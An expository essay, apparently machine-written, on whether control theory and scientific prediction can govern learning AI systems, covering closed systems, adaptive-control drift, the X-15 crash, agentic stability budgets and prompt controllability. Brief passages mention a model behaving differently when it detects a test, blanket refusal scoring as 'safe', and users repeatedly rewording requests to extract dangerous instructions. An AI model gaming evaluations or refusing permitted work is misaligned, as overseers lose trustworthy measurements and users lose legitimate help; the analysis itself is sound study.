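# Whether methods of scientific prediction and control can be extended to governing learning systems

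## Closed systems and systems that learn

Predicting a system means saying in advance what it will do, and controlling it means acting on it so that it does what someone wants. The classical methods for both were developed in astronomy, physics and engineering for objects that stay the same while people study them, such as planets, pendulums and steam engines. A learning system's future responses depend on changes that experience or training makes to its parameters (the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it turns input into output), its memory or its tools. AI systems built on large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests, can change in all of these ways, sometimes in the middle of a task. Companies and governments still have to decide what such systems may do, and last month's safety test is of little use to them if the version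 tested no longer exists. Control engineers, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how many of the classical methods still work for learning systems.

### What prediction and control require

Take a room with a heater and a thermostat. It is 5 degrees outside. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and the outdoor temperature, and the heater adds 2 degrees for each hour that it runs. Write T for the indoor temperature, a for the leak (0.1), b for the strength of the heater (2) and u for the share of the hour that the heater is on. An hour later the temperature is

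T + a(5 − T) + bu

and it settles where loss equals gain, at 5 + bu/a. Someone who knows a, b and the weather can do without the thermostat: a timer that runs the heater for 45 minutes in every hour will hold the room at 20 degrees. That is prediction, and it needs all of those numbers to be right. If the outdoor temperature drops to 2 degrees, the room with the timer drifts down to 17.

The thermostat needs only a reading of T, a heater that reliably warms the room, and enough power for the coldest day. Nobody has to know the value of a. When the weather gets colder, the heater runs for 54 minutes instead of 45. Control can therefore succeed where prediction fails, because repeated measurement replaces knowledge of the room.

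Now suppose that the heating changes the room. Warm air dries out the window frames, so every full hour of heating adds 0.0001 to the leak, a. After about ten days, a has reached 0.12. The timer's 45 minutes would now leave the room at 17.5 degrees, while the thermostat still holds it at 20. After about sixteen days, a passes 0.133, and even a heater that never switches off can no longer keep the room at 20. Until then, someone watching only the temperature would have seen nothing wrong, although the heater was running for longer and longer. Adaptive control, in which the controller also re-estimates quantities like a as it runs, could not fix this, because a better estimate does not make the heater stronger. The problem is worse if the room's occupants have learned that a hot radiator means stuffy air and open the windows wide as soon as it warms up. More heating then makes the room colder,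 so a thermostat that responds to cold by heating drives the temperature away from its target.

### Two conditions for a closed system

The room with the fixed leak, on a day of steady weather, is what philosophers of science call a closed system, one in which the same cause regularly has the same effect. The term comes from Bhaskar's *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), the founding work of critical realism, which holds that causes are powers of things and that regular sequences of events are only their occasional result. *Reconstructing Bhaskar's Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity* (McWherter 2012) lays out his argument step by step. The argument starts from the laboratory, where scientists work hard to create settings in which event A is always followed by event B. This work would be pointless if B followed A just as reliably everywhere else, so the world outside the laboratory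 must be, to a significant extent, open. But what scientists learn inside the laboratory does bear on the causal laws at work outside it. A law must then be the tendency of some mechanism, which other mechanisms can mask, rather than the sequence of events itself.

Bhaskar drew larger conclusions from this, including a case against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Spurrett (2000), in *Bhaskar on Open and Closed Systems*, objects that the argument "grossly overreaches itself". The objection does not affect the definition, because an engineer who is a physicalist can still want to know whether a system is closed.

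A system is closed if it meets two conditions, which Sayer describes in *Method in Social Science*. The intrinsic condition is that the object does not change. A clock whose spring suffers from metal fatigue, for example, will not keep regular time. The extrinsic condition is that the outside influences that affect the result stay constant. A political campaign has no regular effect if the public's sympathies are shifting for other reasons. In the heated room, a and b fall under the intrinsic condition and the weather falls under the extrinsic one. Sayer argues that people violate both conditions, because their actions change their surroundings and their "capacity for learning and self-change violates the intrinsic condition". A machine that learns violates the intrinsic condition for the same reason.

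He makes two further points that matter to anyone who tests such machines. First, a slowly changing system will seem to meet both conditions for being closed if it is watched only briefly. Second, a formula can predict a closed system well while leaving out its mechanism. One can relate the speed of a record player's turntable to its control settings without knowing that there is anything underneath, but the formula fails when the machine breaks down. A test score that has so far matched an AI model's behavior in use may likewise leave out the mechanism behind that behavior, and may stop matching if the mechanism changes.

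A theory can also explain without predicting. Evolutionary theory explains how species change but doesn't predict which species will appear, and geologists who know how oil forms still have to drill to find it. Sayer argues that scientists in both fields lack a full description of the circumstances, and that nobody should expect to have one in an open system. Similarly, someone who knows exactly how a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters may still be unable to predict what the model will learn.

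### Whether closure comes in degrees

Hardly any system outside a laboratory or the solar system strictly meets both conditions. If closure is all or nothing, methods that require it seem not to apply to AI systems, but if it comes in degrees, they might apply to the extent that a system is closed. Critical realists and their critics have debated this question, mostly in relation to economics.

Fleetwood, in *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*, defends the strict view but allows closed systems to involve chance, as long as the probabilities are stable. He counts a system as closed if it shows either a deterministic regularity (whenever x, then y) or a stochastic one (whenever x, then on average y). A system is open if its events are chaotic or show only what the economist Tony Lawson calls demi-regs, rough patterns of the form "whenever x, then sometimes, but not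 always, y". For example, when wages rise, people sometimes offer to work more. On this account, most of social life consists of demi-regs.

Fleetwood's opponents want a category between open and closed systems. Karlsson, himself a critical realist, argues that workplaces must be partly closed, because no work could get done in one without regularities, where hours, tasks and pay changed from day to day. Fleetwood replies that demi-regs are all the order a workplace needs, and asks how many exceptions a "partial" regularity may have before it stops being a regularity. He does accept *restricted* closure, which is complete but confined to a stretch of time and space, as when a regularity holds for one year or only in Britain. He imagines a researcher who fits an equation to data from 2005 to 2010, finds that it fails on data running to 2014, and repairs it with an extra variable. In his view,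 she has described two systems rather than shown that one stayed closed throughout, and she has no assurance that the second description will hold for longer than the first.

Fleetwood and the economists Chick and Dow, whom he discusses, also disagree about how to define closure. Fleetwood defines it by its outcome, the regularity. Chick and Dow define it by the structure of the system, and they list the possibility that agents learn among the features that make a system open. The same system can therefore be closed under one definition and open under the other. A system that is changing internally may go on giving regular results for a while, as the thermostat's room did for sixteen days, and a governor who looks only at results will call it closed until it fails.

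For governing AI, restricted closure is the more useful notion because it replaces the vague question of how closed a model is with the testable question of how long, and across what range of uses, its measured failure rate holds. Those who say closure comes in degrees are still right about its conditions, whether or not they are right about the regularity. A developer can secure the intrinsic condition but not the extrinsic one, or secure it for one component but not another.

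### What changes when an AI system learns

A language model usually selects its words by chance, according to probabilities that it computes from the text before it. One can write the probability of an output y as

P(y | x, c; θ, m, k)

where x is the request, c the conversation up to that point, θ the parameters, m the system's stored memory and k its tools. Everything after the semicolon is something the system carries with it from one task to the next, and it is reasonable to count that as its inner make-up. Everything before the semicolon reaches it from outside. The intrinsic condition then requires θ, m and k to stay fixed. The extrinsic condition requires the mix of requests and conversations to stay the same, along with whatever else in the surroundings affects what an output leads to.

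Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, changes θ and so breaks the intrinsic condition. In one respect it is the easiest change to manage, because it happens at a known time. The parameters stay constant between rounds of fine-tuning, so the results of a test run in that interval apply until the next round. After that, some of them may no longer hold.

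Lasting memory changes m but not θ. An assistant that keeps notes on past jobs and reads them before the next one may answer the same request differently in March and in June, although nobody has retrained it. If "the system" means only the parameters, the notes are part of its surroundings. But the system a bank or hospital installs includes the notes, so for anyone governing that system, the intrinsic condition is the one that fails. The change also has no single date, because every job may add to the notes.

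A system changes k when it writes its own tools. For example, it might write a small program to search a database, save it and call it again later. Sayer remarks that both conditions imply that no new powers are developing in the system, but a saved tool is a new power because it lets the system do with one command something it could not do reliably before. If the program also alters files or services that other people rely on, the extrinsic condition fails too.

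In-context learning is a change in how a model responds within one conversation while its parameters stay fixed. A model shown five examples of reports rewritten in a house style will rewrite a sixth in that style, but it won't carry the style into a new conversation. The rule that maps the whole text to the answer stays the same, and only c has grown. Judged by what the system carries from task to task, this breaks the extrinsic condition but not the intrinsic one. The distinction becomes less clear when a single task runs for days, and it disappears when the system saves the conversation, because the context has then become memory.

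Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. It can change the failure rate even when the system itself stays the same. Suppose a model mishandles 1 per cent of routine requests and 20 per cent of unusual ones. If 5 per cent of the requests in a test are unusual, the model fails on just under 2 per cent of them all. If 30 per cent are unusual in actual use, it fails on 6.7 per cent. Testing can itself create such a difference if a model responds differently when its input looks like a test, and using more test questions does not solve that problem.

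A frozen model, whose parameters θ are no longer updated, therefore restores only part of the intrinsic condition, because its memory and tools can still change unless someone freezes them too. Freezing does nothing to restore the extrinsic condition. Sayer allows that some machines, such as autopilots, behave regularly in conditions that nobody can forecast. They can do so because their designers know the general nature of each input that is likely to arrive. Designers do not have this knowledge for a system that accepts any request a person can put into words.

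### Artefacts that could have been otherwise

Even if every AI system were frozen on the day of its release, a further difficulty would remain. People choose an AI model's data, design and training, and next year they will choose differently, whereas astronomers have only one solar system to study. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made this the central puzzle of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, which takes up the problem of how anyone can make empirical claims about systems that "given different circumstances, might be quite other than they are".

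*Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* takes up his question with AI as a main example. Simon described an artefact as the meeting point of an inner environment, its own substance and organisation, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it operates. These correspond closely to the two conditions of closure. While the inner environment suits the outer one, the artefact's behaviour reveals little about how it is built. In ordinary use a bridge is just a smooth surface for vehicles, and people learn what it is made of only when it is overloaded. Two AI systems built on different principles may likewise perform alike in ordinary use but behave differently under strain, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other in exactly the situations where safety is at stake.

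*Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* also distinguishes forecasters, who ask which artefacts will exist, from designers, who ask which ones ought to exist. Political decisions affect which artefacts exist. The ban on human cloning, for example, stopped people from cloning humans and from improving the technique. Those who govern AI are both forecasters and designers. Unlike astronomers, they can make some forecasts come true by forbidding whatever would falsify them.

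AI safety researchers need to learn about systems that nobody has built yet, a difficulty Nora Ammann calls the problem of epistemic access. Her series of posts *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment* distinguishes three strategies for gaining such knowledge. The first is tinkering, in which researchers experiment on present-day models, watch how they fail and hope that some of the findings carry over to more capable ones. The second, idealisation, starts from theories of perfect reasoning, such as decision theory, and works out how an agent would behave as it approached the ideal. The third is to study intelligence in the wild, in evolution, brains or societies, and treat intelligent behaviour as a natural phenomenon of which AI is one more case. Ammann adds that a single research programme may mix these strategies.

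Each strategy assumes that something stays constant while the systems change. The tinkerer assumes that the link between today's models and tomorrow's will hold, the theorist that systems will keep tending toward the ideal, and the student of nature that intelligence itself will stay the same. Tinkering has the great advantage that experiments can prove it wrong, whereas idealised theories are hard to ground in evidence. But these experiments test only the present model, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the next one.

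### Who governs, and five answers

At least three parties govern a learning system, and each sees a different part of it. The developer, which trains the model, can inspect the parameters and training data, run tests before release, retrain the model and withdraw it from a service that the developer hosts. The operator, the firm or public body that uses the system, sees the requests and outputs in its own deployment and controls the instructions, the tools and often the memory. It usually cannot see the parameters, so an update by the developer may break the intrinsic condition without the operator knowing. If the developer has published the parameters for download, the operator can fine-tune the model itself, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. A regulator sees mainly what the other two report and the results of any tests it has the power to demand. It can change the rules, impose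 penalties or order a product off the market, but it usually acts more slowly than the developer or the operator. None of the three observes θ, m, k and the conditions of use together.

Researchers have given five answers to whether these parties can govern a learning system by prediction and control. Advocates of feedback control say yes, provided that someone keeps measuring what the system does and uses the error to choose the next intervention. Statistical forecasters would estimate from past records how often and how badly the system will go wrong, as other fields do for accidents or storms. A third group would restrict what the system can do and prove that nothing within those limits is dangerous, whatever it learns. A fourth group rejects all three approaches, arguing that no amount of data or ingenuity can make a sufficiently intelligent learner predictable. The last group has given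 up looking for a permanent method and wants rules that the governing bodies revise as the system changes.

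## The case for feedback control of systems that learn

Engineers use feedback because they rarely have complete knowledge of the systems they control. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, names three main uses: stabilising a system that would otherwise run away, reducing the effect of outside disturbances, and making the result less sensitive to changes in the system being controlled, which engineers call the plant. The last two uses address the two ways a system can fail to be closed. Bitmead quotes the control theorist Karl Åström: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given". An advocate of feedback can therefore accept that AI systems are not closed and still argue for using feedback to control them, since engineers already use it on aircraft and sugar mills, which are not closed either.

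A controller with fixed settings can cope with only so much change, and aircraft designers reached that limit in the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to the autopilots of high-performance aircraft, which fly in such varied conditions that settings suited to one part of a flight are wrong for another. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted each setting in whichever direction reduced the error, but it could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. From the 1960s on, researchers replaced it with rules derived from proofs of stability. These proofs are the strongest part of the engineers' case, and the simplest is short enough to give in full.

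### A controller that learns while it runs

Let x be the distance between what a system is doing and what its owner wants, and suppose that

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the controller's push and a is a constant that nobody knows. (The letters have new meanings here: x is no longer a request, and k will be a number rather than a set of tools.) If a is positive, any error feeds on itself and grows exponentially. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so u = −kx, where k is called the gain. Then dx/dt = (a − k)x, and the error shrinks as long as k is larger than a. An engineer who knew a would choose a larger k and go home. Since nobody knows it, let the gain rise for as long as there is any error:

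dk/dt = x²

Now two quantities are changing at once, and each affects the other. The method of proof, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to combine them into a single quantity that can only fall. Take

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2

which is zero only when the error is zero and the gain is exactly 1 above a. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x · (a − k)x + (k − a − 1) · x² = −x²

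The unknown a has cancelled out. V is never negative and falls at the rate x², so the total of x² over all future time cannot exceed V's initial value. Also, x and k stay within limits, and x cannot change abruptly. If the error x kept rising back above some fixed size, the total of x² would eventually exceed its bound, so x must go to zero. The controller does not need the value of a, even though the constant appears in the proof.

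Suppose a = 1, the initial error is 1 and the initial gain is 0. Dividing one equation by the other gives x² = 1 + 2k − k². The error grows at first because the gain is too small, and it peaks at √2, or about 1.41, when the gain passes 1 after about 0.6 units of time. By time 3 the error is below 0.1, and the gain settles at 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The controller has succeeded without identifying a, since a system with a = 0.5 and an initial error of 1.85 would end up with the same gain.

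According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, controllers in adaptive control can generally follow their targets without learning the true parameters. Learning those parameters requires the data to meet further conditions. This result is attractive for governing AI because, if something similar held for a language model, a regulator could keep the model's behaviour within limits without being able to explain it.

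Even in this small case, the proof guarantees only that the system will settle, whatever the value of a. Someone who doesn't know a can't tell how large the error will get first. From the same start, the error peaks at √(1 + a²), so with a = 10 it passes 10 before it falls.

The proof also assumes that the push works in the expected direction. Suppose the push is reversed, so that dx/dt = x − u. The controller now increases the error, the larger error raises the gain, and the solution x = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at time 1. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the direction of the push among the things a designer must know in what it calls the ideal case, along with the delay before the push takes effect and an upper limit on the model's complexity. In 1983 Nussbaum found a way to control such a system without knowing the direction, but Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that relaxing such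 assumptions can make the controller less robust or require much more computation.

### Drift and the parts that the model leaves out

Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a steady side wind:

dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

The gain never settles. It is a running total of squared errors, so it never falls, and it could settle only if the error went to zero. But at zero error the wind still pushes x away at the rate d. Once the gain is large, the error is close to d/(k − a), and the gain grows roughly as the cube root of 3d²t. With a = 1 and d = 1, it reaches about 15 after 1,000 units of time and about 145 after a million. Engineers call this parameter drift.

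The error shrinks as the gain drifts upward, and in this equation the drift does no harm because no gain is too high. But a real system has parts that the equation leaves out. Suppose the push goes through a motor and a valve, each of which responds with a lag of 0.1 units of time. A standard stability calculation shows that the system is then stable only while the gain is between 1 and 16.2. The drifting gain passes 16.2 after roughly 1,100 units of time. Then x starts to swing back and forth, and each swing adds to the total of squared errors, so the learning rule that had stabilised the system now destabilises it by raising the gain even faster. Before the swings began, someone watching only x would have seen slow improvement, as in the room with the drying window frames.

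In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed that the adaptive controllers of the day were open to failures of this kind. They studied plants with fast dynamics missing from the model and a disturbance in the output that the controller could not measure. Under those conditions, two parts of the loop could amplify signals without limit. A reference signal that oscillated at certain frequencies, or a small steady disturbance, could then drive up the gain until it excited the omitted dynamics. The stability proofs were correct, but they covered only plants that matched the model, and no real plant matches its model exactly. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal under the same title, an editor's note said that adaptive control researchers had been discussing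 it for years, and the journal printed a commentary by Åström after it.

Drift can lead to bursting instead of runaway. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe bursting as a pattern in which a system behaves well for a long time, goes wrong suddenly and then recovers. Their example is a controller that adjusts its settings at each step, so that each new output is g times the last one plus a constant. The output is stable while g lies between −1 and 1. When the output is steady, the data contain little information about the right settings, and small disturbances can push g towards −1 without anyone noticing. Near −1 the output swings widely, overshooting on alternate sides. These swings provide the information the controller needs to correct its settings, so the output becomes steady again and the drift can restart. A long steady record is therefore weak evidence that such a controller has learned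 the right settings, because it may only mean that nothing has tested them lately.

### The X-15 crash

A rocket plane with adaptive control had already crashed, killing its pilot. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams, went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, it was the only aircraft in the programme with an adaptive flight control system. The accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died either when the plane broke up or when it hit the ground.

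The Aviationist's *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017) attributes the last stage of the accident to the plane's adaptive controller, built by Honeywell. As the plane fell into thicker air, the controller made it pitch up and down, and the growing aerodynamic forces tore it apart. This account is physically plausible because the same movement of a control surface produces far more force in thick air than in thin air. A gain that is right at the top of the flight is therefore too high further down, and the controller has to reduce it quickly.

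But the plane was out of control before that oscillation began, and investigators have considered several possible causes. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended that the control room receive the plane's heading by radio and that doctors screen future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Both measures address the danger of a crew losing track of where the aircraft is pointing. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* concentrates on the electrical system. Decades later, NASA engineers proposed a full review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, because they still saw open questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. The review describes the crash as the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

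The controller probably did not start the accident, but it may have removed the last chance of recovery. The accident is poor evidence for drift, since the oscillation came from a rapid change in the air and not from a slow rise in the gain. It supports the more general worry of Rohrs and colleagues that a controller that adjusts itself well under the conditions its designers assumed can do damage outside them.

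### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest way to stop drift is a dead zone, a range of small errors in which the controller stops learning. In the steady wind example, a dead zone could keep the gain fixed whenever the error is below 0.2. The wind holds the error at 1/(k − 1), which falls to 0.2 when the gain reaches 6, so the drift stops well short of 16.2. If the dead zone were 0.05 instead, the gain would have to reach 21 before learning stopped, and the system would start to oscillate before then. The designer therefore needs to know an upper limit on the disturbance to choose the width. The mathematician Vladimir Yakubovich, whose work Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise, used learning rules with a dead zone to extend his methods to adaptive control, and he assumed in his proof that the signal driving the disturbance stays within a known interval. The designer also has to accept the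 small error that remains.

Another remedy is to limit the parameters themselves, which engineers call projection. The controller can adjust each parameter freely within a permitted range but cannot move it outside that range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) applies projection to Rohrs's example and shows that all signals stay bounded for a restricted class of omitted dynamics, which the paper calculates explicitly. Choosing the limits is difficult. *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017) assumes that a suitable range is known. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for choosing the bound. In the worked example, a limit of 12 is safe if a = 1. If a = 3, the system with the same two lags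 is stable only for gains between 3 and 9.8, so a limit of 12 no longer ensures stability. The designer therefore needs some information about a to set a safe limit, even though the controller was meant to work without it.

A designer can also leave the learning rule unchanged and ensure that its inputs are persistently exciting. This means that over every time interval of some fixed length, the signals vary enough in every direction to reveal all the unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a theorem that, for one class of systems, everything stays bounded if the level of excitation is larger than a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. When excitation is below that level, the parameters grow without bound for some systems and disturbances. In the worked example the target is zero, so as control reduces the error, it also removes the variation needed for learning.

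Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum named that conflict between keeping a system steady and finding out about it the problem of dual control. It came up in practice in NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, which flew a drone that learned its own aerodynamics in the air. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021) describe the project in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*. The drone started with a guess at its aerodynamic properties. Small oscillating movements of the control surfaces supplied the variation, onboard software updated the model from the response, and an adaptive controller made up for the difference between the current model and the real aircraft. In simulation, the team found that a controller that rejected disturbances too well made the model harder to identify. For an AI system in use, persistent excitation would mean deliberately sending it unusual requests for as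 long as it operates, including some that it may handle badly.

Learn-to-Fly is about the best evidence that a controller can control a plant while its model is still being learned. Snyder and colleagues also address a trade-off in conventional adaptive controllers, which lose robustness when they adapt fast. They put a filter between the part that estimates and the part that acts, so that quick changes in the estimate do not cause abrupt movements. But the drone had much less to learn than the name suggests. Its geometry and mass were known, its motion could be measured, and it had to learn only the terms and coefficients of equations whose general form came from physics. A human pilot also handled take-off and landing.

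Specialists differ on how far adaptive control has proved itself in ordinary use. Annaswamy and Fradkov list applications in ship autopilots, cement mills, chemical reactors, paper machines and several unmanned aircraft. Bitmead finds it sobering that so few adaptive controllers are in service outside telecommunications after so many decades. These views are compatible, since a long list of applications can still be a small share of all controllers. Annaswamy and Fradkov also concede that industry has adopted adaptive methods more slowly than some rival techniques. A shortage of usable safety margins may be one reason. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* notes that the theory of robust adaptive control dates from the early 1980s, but that margins an engineer could calculate and rely on long remained an open problem.

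The hardest case in the control literature is also the one closest to modern AI. Annaswamy and Fradkov imagine a neural network that has been trained to control a plant well, and a plant that then changes in a way nobody anticipated. They expect such a system to be highly prone to bursting, and describe the guarantees one would want as an open problem. Most existing proofs for neural controllers cover only networks whose outermost layer alone learns, which keeps the mathematics close to that of the worked example. When the inner layers learn too, the error depends on the parameters in too complicated a way for these proofs to apply.

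### Agents that change their own controllers

In the worked example, the controller can change one number. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by choosing its own steps and using software tools, may change its memory, tools or plan during a task. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) ask how to describe mathematically a control loop that contains such an agent, for example in a vehicle. They define agency as the authority to alter parts of the controller while it runs. A thermostat that works for years without human help has autonomy but no agency in this sense, because its rule never changes. They distinguish five levels of agency, each including the powers of the levels below it.

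| Level | What the agent may change while running | Dynamics this adds | Design rule in Eslami and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed rule | Fixed system, with delays from sensing and computing | Ordinary stability analysis |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Time-varying system | Limit the speed of adaptation |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses, from a given set | Switched system | Set a minimum average time between switches, and a longer one when delays grow |
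| 4 | How its components connect | Hybrid system: smooth change interrupted by jumps in structure | Limit how often it reconfigures |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of the controller | Hybrid system whose design also evolves | Keep all the changes together within one stability budget |

Control theory has long had methods for each kind of change by itself. Eslami and Yu's contribution concerns what happens when the agent makes several kinds at once. Switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system if it happens too often, because each switch may give the error a kick and the error needs time to die down before the next one. If the parameters are also adapting, the error dies down more slowly, so the agent has to wait longer between switches. Write γ for the rate at which the system would settle if nothing in the controller changed. The condition for stability is then

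γ > (cost of adaptation) + (cost of redesign) + (cost of delay) + (cost of switching) + (cost of reconfiguration)

Each penalty is how fast or often something happens multiplied by how strongly it disturbs the system. The penalty for switching, for example, is ln ν / T, where ν is the largest factor by which one switch can multiply the measure of error (the counterpart of V above) and T is the average time between switches.

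In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, γ is 0.609 and ν is 2.2, so with no adaptation and no delay the agent must wait at least 1.30 seconds on average between strategy switches. The faster the agent adapts, the longer it must wait. Their other constants imply a minimum of 1.61 seconds at an adaptation rate of 0.15 and about 6 seconds at 0.6. Above 0.76, no waiting time satisfies the condition. Eslami and Yu also show how to enforce a waiting time without a clock, by letting the agent switch only when its preference for the alternative passes a margin, so that small fluctuations in its assessment cannot make it switch back and forth.

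Eslami and Yu's simulations are weaker evidence than their theorem. In the stable run, the destabilizing terms total 0.217 less than the stability budget, and the error dies out. In the unstable run, they exceed the budget by 4.662, and the error explodes. But Eslami and Yu changed the speed of adaptation, the delay and the waiting time together between the two runs, and in the unstable one the switching term alone, 1.97, is more than three times the whole budget. The run therefore doesn't show that the combination matters. In the equations they print for it, the adapting parameter follows the state of the system but has no effect on it. They also give two values for the waiting time at which instability set in when there was no delay, 1.2 seconds in the text and 1.35 in a caption. If 1.35 is correct, the system is still unstable at 1.33 seconds, so a rule that guarantees stability above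 1.30 seconds cannot be right for it.

The budget is most useful for thinking about who may change what. Eslami and Yu point out that when different agents control the speed of learning, the switching and the reconfiguration, none of them can check the condition alone. The same holds for the parties who govern an AI system. A developer may push frequent updates while an operator adds tools, each within limits that would be safe if the other changed nothing. They would have to agree on how to divide the margin, or someone would have to supervise both.

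But calculating the budget for a language model would require γ and the other constants, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounds of this sort may be hard to verify for such models. They also set the term that represents ambiguity in language to zero, which is a large omission for a system that takes its instructions in words. And the theorem assumes that every configuration the agent can adopt would settle down if held fixed. An engineer can check this for a list of flight controllers, but nobody can check it in advance for tools that the agent has yet to write.

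### Whether harm can serve as the error

Every proof described here requires an error that the controller can measure, a model whose form is known even if its parameters are not, and a disturbance with an upper limit. The first requirement means that these proofs apply to governing an AI system only if the controller can measure harmful behaviour as it measures x.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, looks like a step in that direction. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a score, and training then adjusts the first model to obtain higher scores. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a control loop in which the model is the plant, human feedback is the signal and the training algorithm is the controller. The parts do correspond, but the signal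 may not be good enough for the proofs to apply.

Suppose that the sensor in the worked example has a constant bias b, so that it reads z = x + b. The controller acts on the reading, and the equations become

dz/dt = (a − k)z − ab and dk/dt = z²

These are the equations for a system with a constant disturbance of size ab. The reading goes to zero, so the controller appears to succeed, but the true error settles at −b and the gain drifts upwards. Human raters and the models trained on their judgements have this kind of bias whenever they regularly miss some type of harm, such as a confident falsehood in a field they don't know. Feedback then reduces the harm that raters report, and may respond more and more strongly to their reports without reducing the harm they miss.

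Serious harm is also rare, whereas x has a value at every moment. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous and inspectors read 1,000 outputs a day, they find nothing on nine days out of ten. If the rate doubles, they still find nothing on eight days out of ten. A controller that acts on the daily count would respond mostly to chance, and waiting for a reliable count would delay its response. Some harms, such as those from bad pension advice, take months to appear, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

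The sign of x also shows which way to push, whereas a harm score of 3 doesn't show which of billions of parameters to change, or how. Training gets around this by trying many outputs and adjusting the system towards those that score better, which works as long as the score ranks those outputs correctly. A system that refuses every request may get the lowest harm score, so developers have to add usefulness to the target. People have to decide how much risk to accept for how much usefulness, because the mathematics doesn't determine the target.

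The requirement that disturbances be bounded is hard to meet when they come from people. Meteorologists can estimate the maximum speed of a side wind, and the wind does not adapt to an autopilot's weaknesses. A user who is trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model will keep changing the request until something works. Even if all three requirements held, the proof would allow the error to rise before it falls. A company can tolerate that when the error is a rude tone, but not when a single failure is irreversible, because feedback corrects an error only after it has begun.

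These objections count against using harm in general as an error signal, but they are much weaker for narrower quantities. A bank can count the payments that its assistant proposes and its staff reverse. An operator can log each attempt to use a tool outside the permitted list, along with the money or computing time used on each task. These measurements are available within minutes or days, the events are frequent enough to measure, and there is an agreed target. A controller can respond by tightening permissions or sending more cases to a human, and the direction of each action's effect is known. The engineers' argument therefore largely applies to these quantities, and the operator can keep the number of reversed payments low without a theory of what the model has learned.

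## Testing whether a generative model can be steered

A controller can only bring a system to a state the system can reach, so engineers check whether a target is reachable before designing a controller for it. People who work with language models usually skip this check. They write an instruction or correct an answer and assume that some wording would get them what they want.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) examines whether suitable prompts can bring a language model to any state. It concludes that they can if one considers only meaningful text, and that an adversary could then do this too. The theorem concerns idealised, well-trained models, so it cannot establish whether a particular model will follow a particular kind of instruction. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for that, which an operator can run with access only to the model's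 inputs and outputs, not its parameters.

### A conversation as a control system

Suppose a user asks for a string of five characters, the model writes eight, the user points out the mistake, and the model tries again. Cheng and colleagues describe this exchange in terms of control theory. Several letters change meaning again here. The *state* x is the text at a given turn. The first state, x₀, is the opening of the conversation, and later states are the model's successive answers. The *input* u is whatever the user does to influence the next answer. The *readout* h turns an answer into a measurement y = h(x), such as the number of characters or a formality score between 0 and 1.

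The *reachable set* from an opening x₀ after t turns contains every measurement y that some sequence of t allowed inputs can produce. A model is *controllable* on a set of targets if every target is reachable from every possible opening. A model that can be made to write five characters after "Hello" but not after "Hey" is not controllable on that target.

The inputs that Nosrati and colleagues list include prompts, edits to a model's parameters, and interventions on its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The definitions in *GenCtrl* allow for any of these, but the experiments use prompts.

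### How many samples the test needs

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. They first divide the possible measurements into N classes. For formality these are ten bands, each 0.1 wide. They then run m independent conversations from the same opening and note which classes turn up. The sample is large enough if

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

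p is the smallest probability the tester cares about, and δ is the risk the tester accepts of missing some class at least that probable. The chance that a single conversation misses a given class of probability p or more is at most 1 − p, so the chance that m conversations all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such classes, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is needed because fewer than N conversations cannot produce N different classes.

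With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so the tester needs 104 conversations.

The bound doesn't depend on how the model works, so testing a large model takes no more conversations than testing a small one. Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on Gemma3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. They used 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the true distribution and repeated the test 200 times. Samples of 104 achieved the 95 per cent confidence that the bound guarantees, and about 40 would have been enough.

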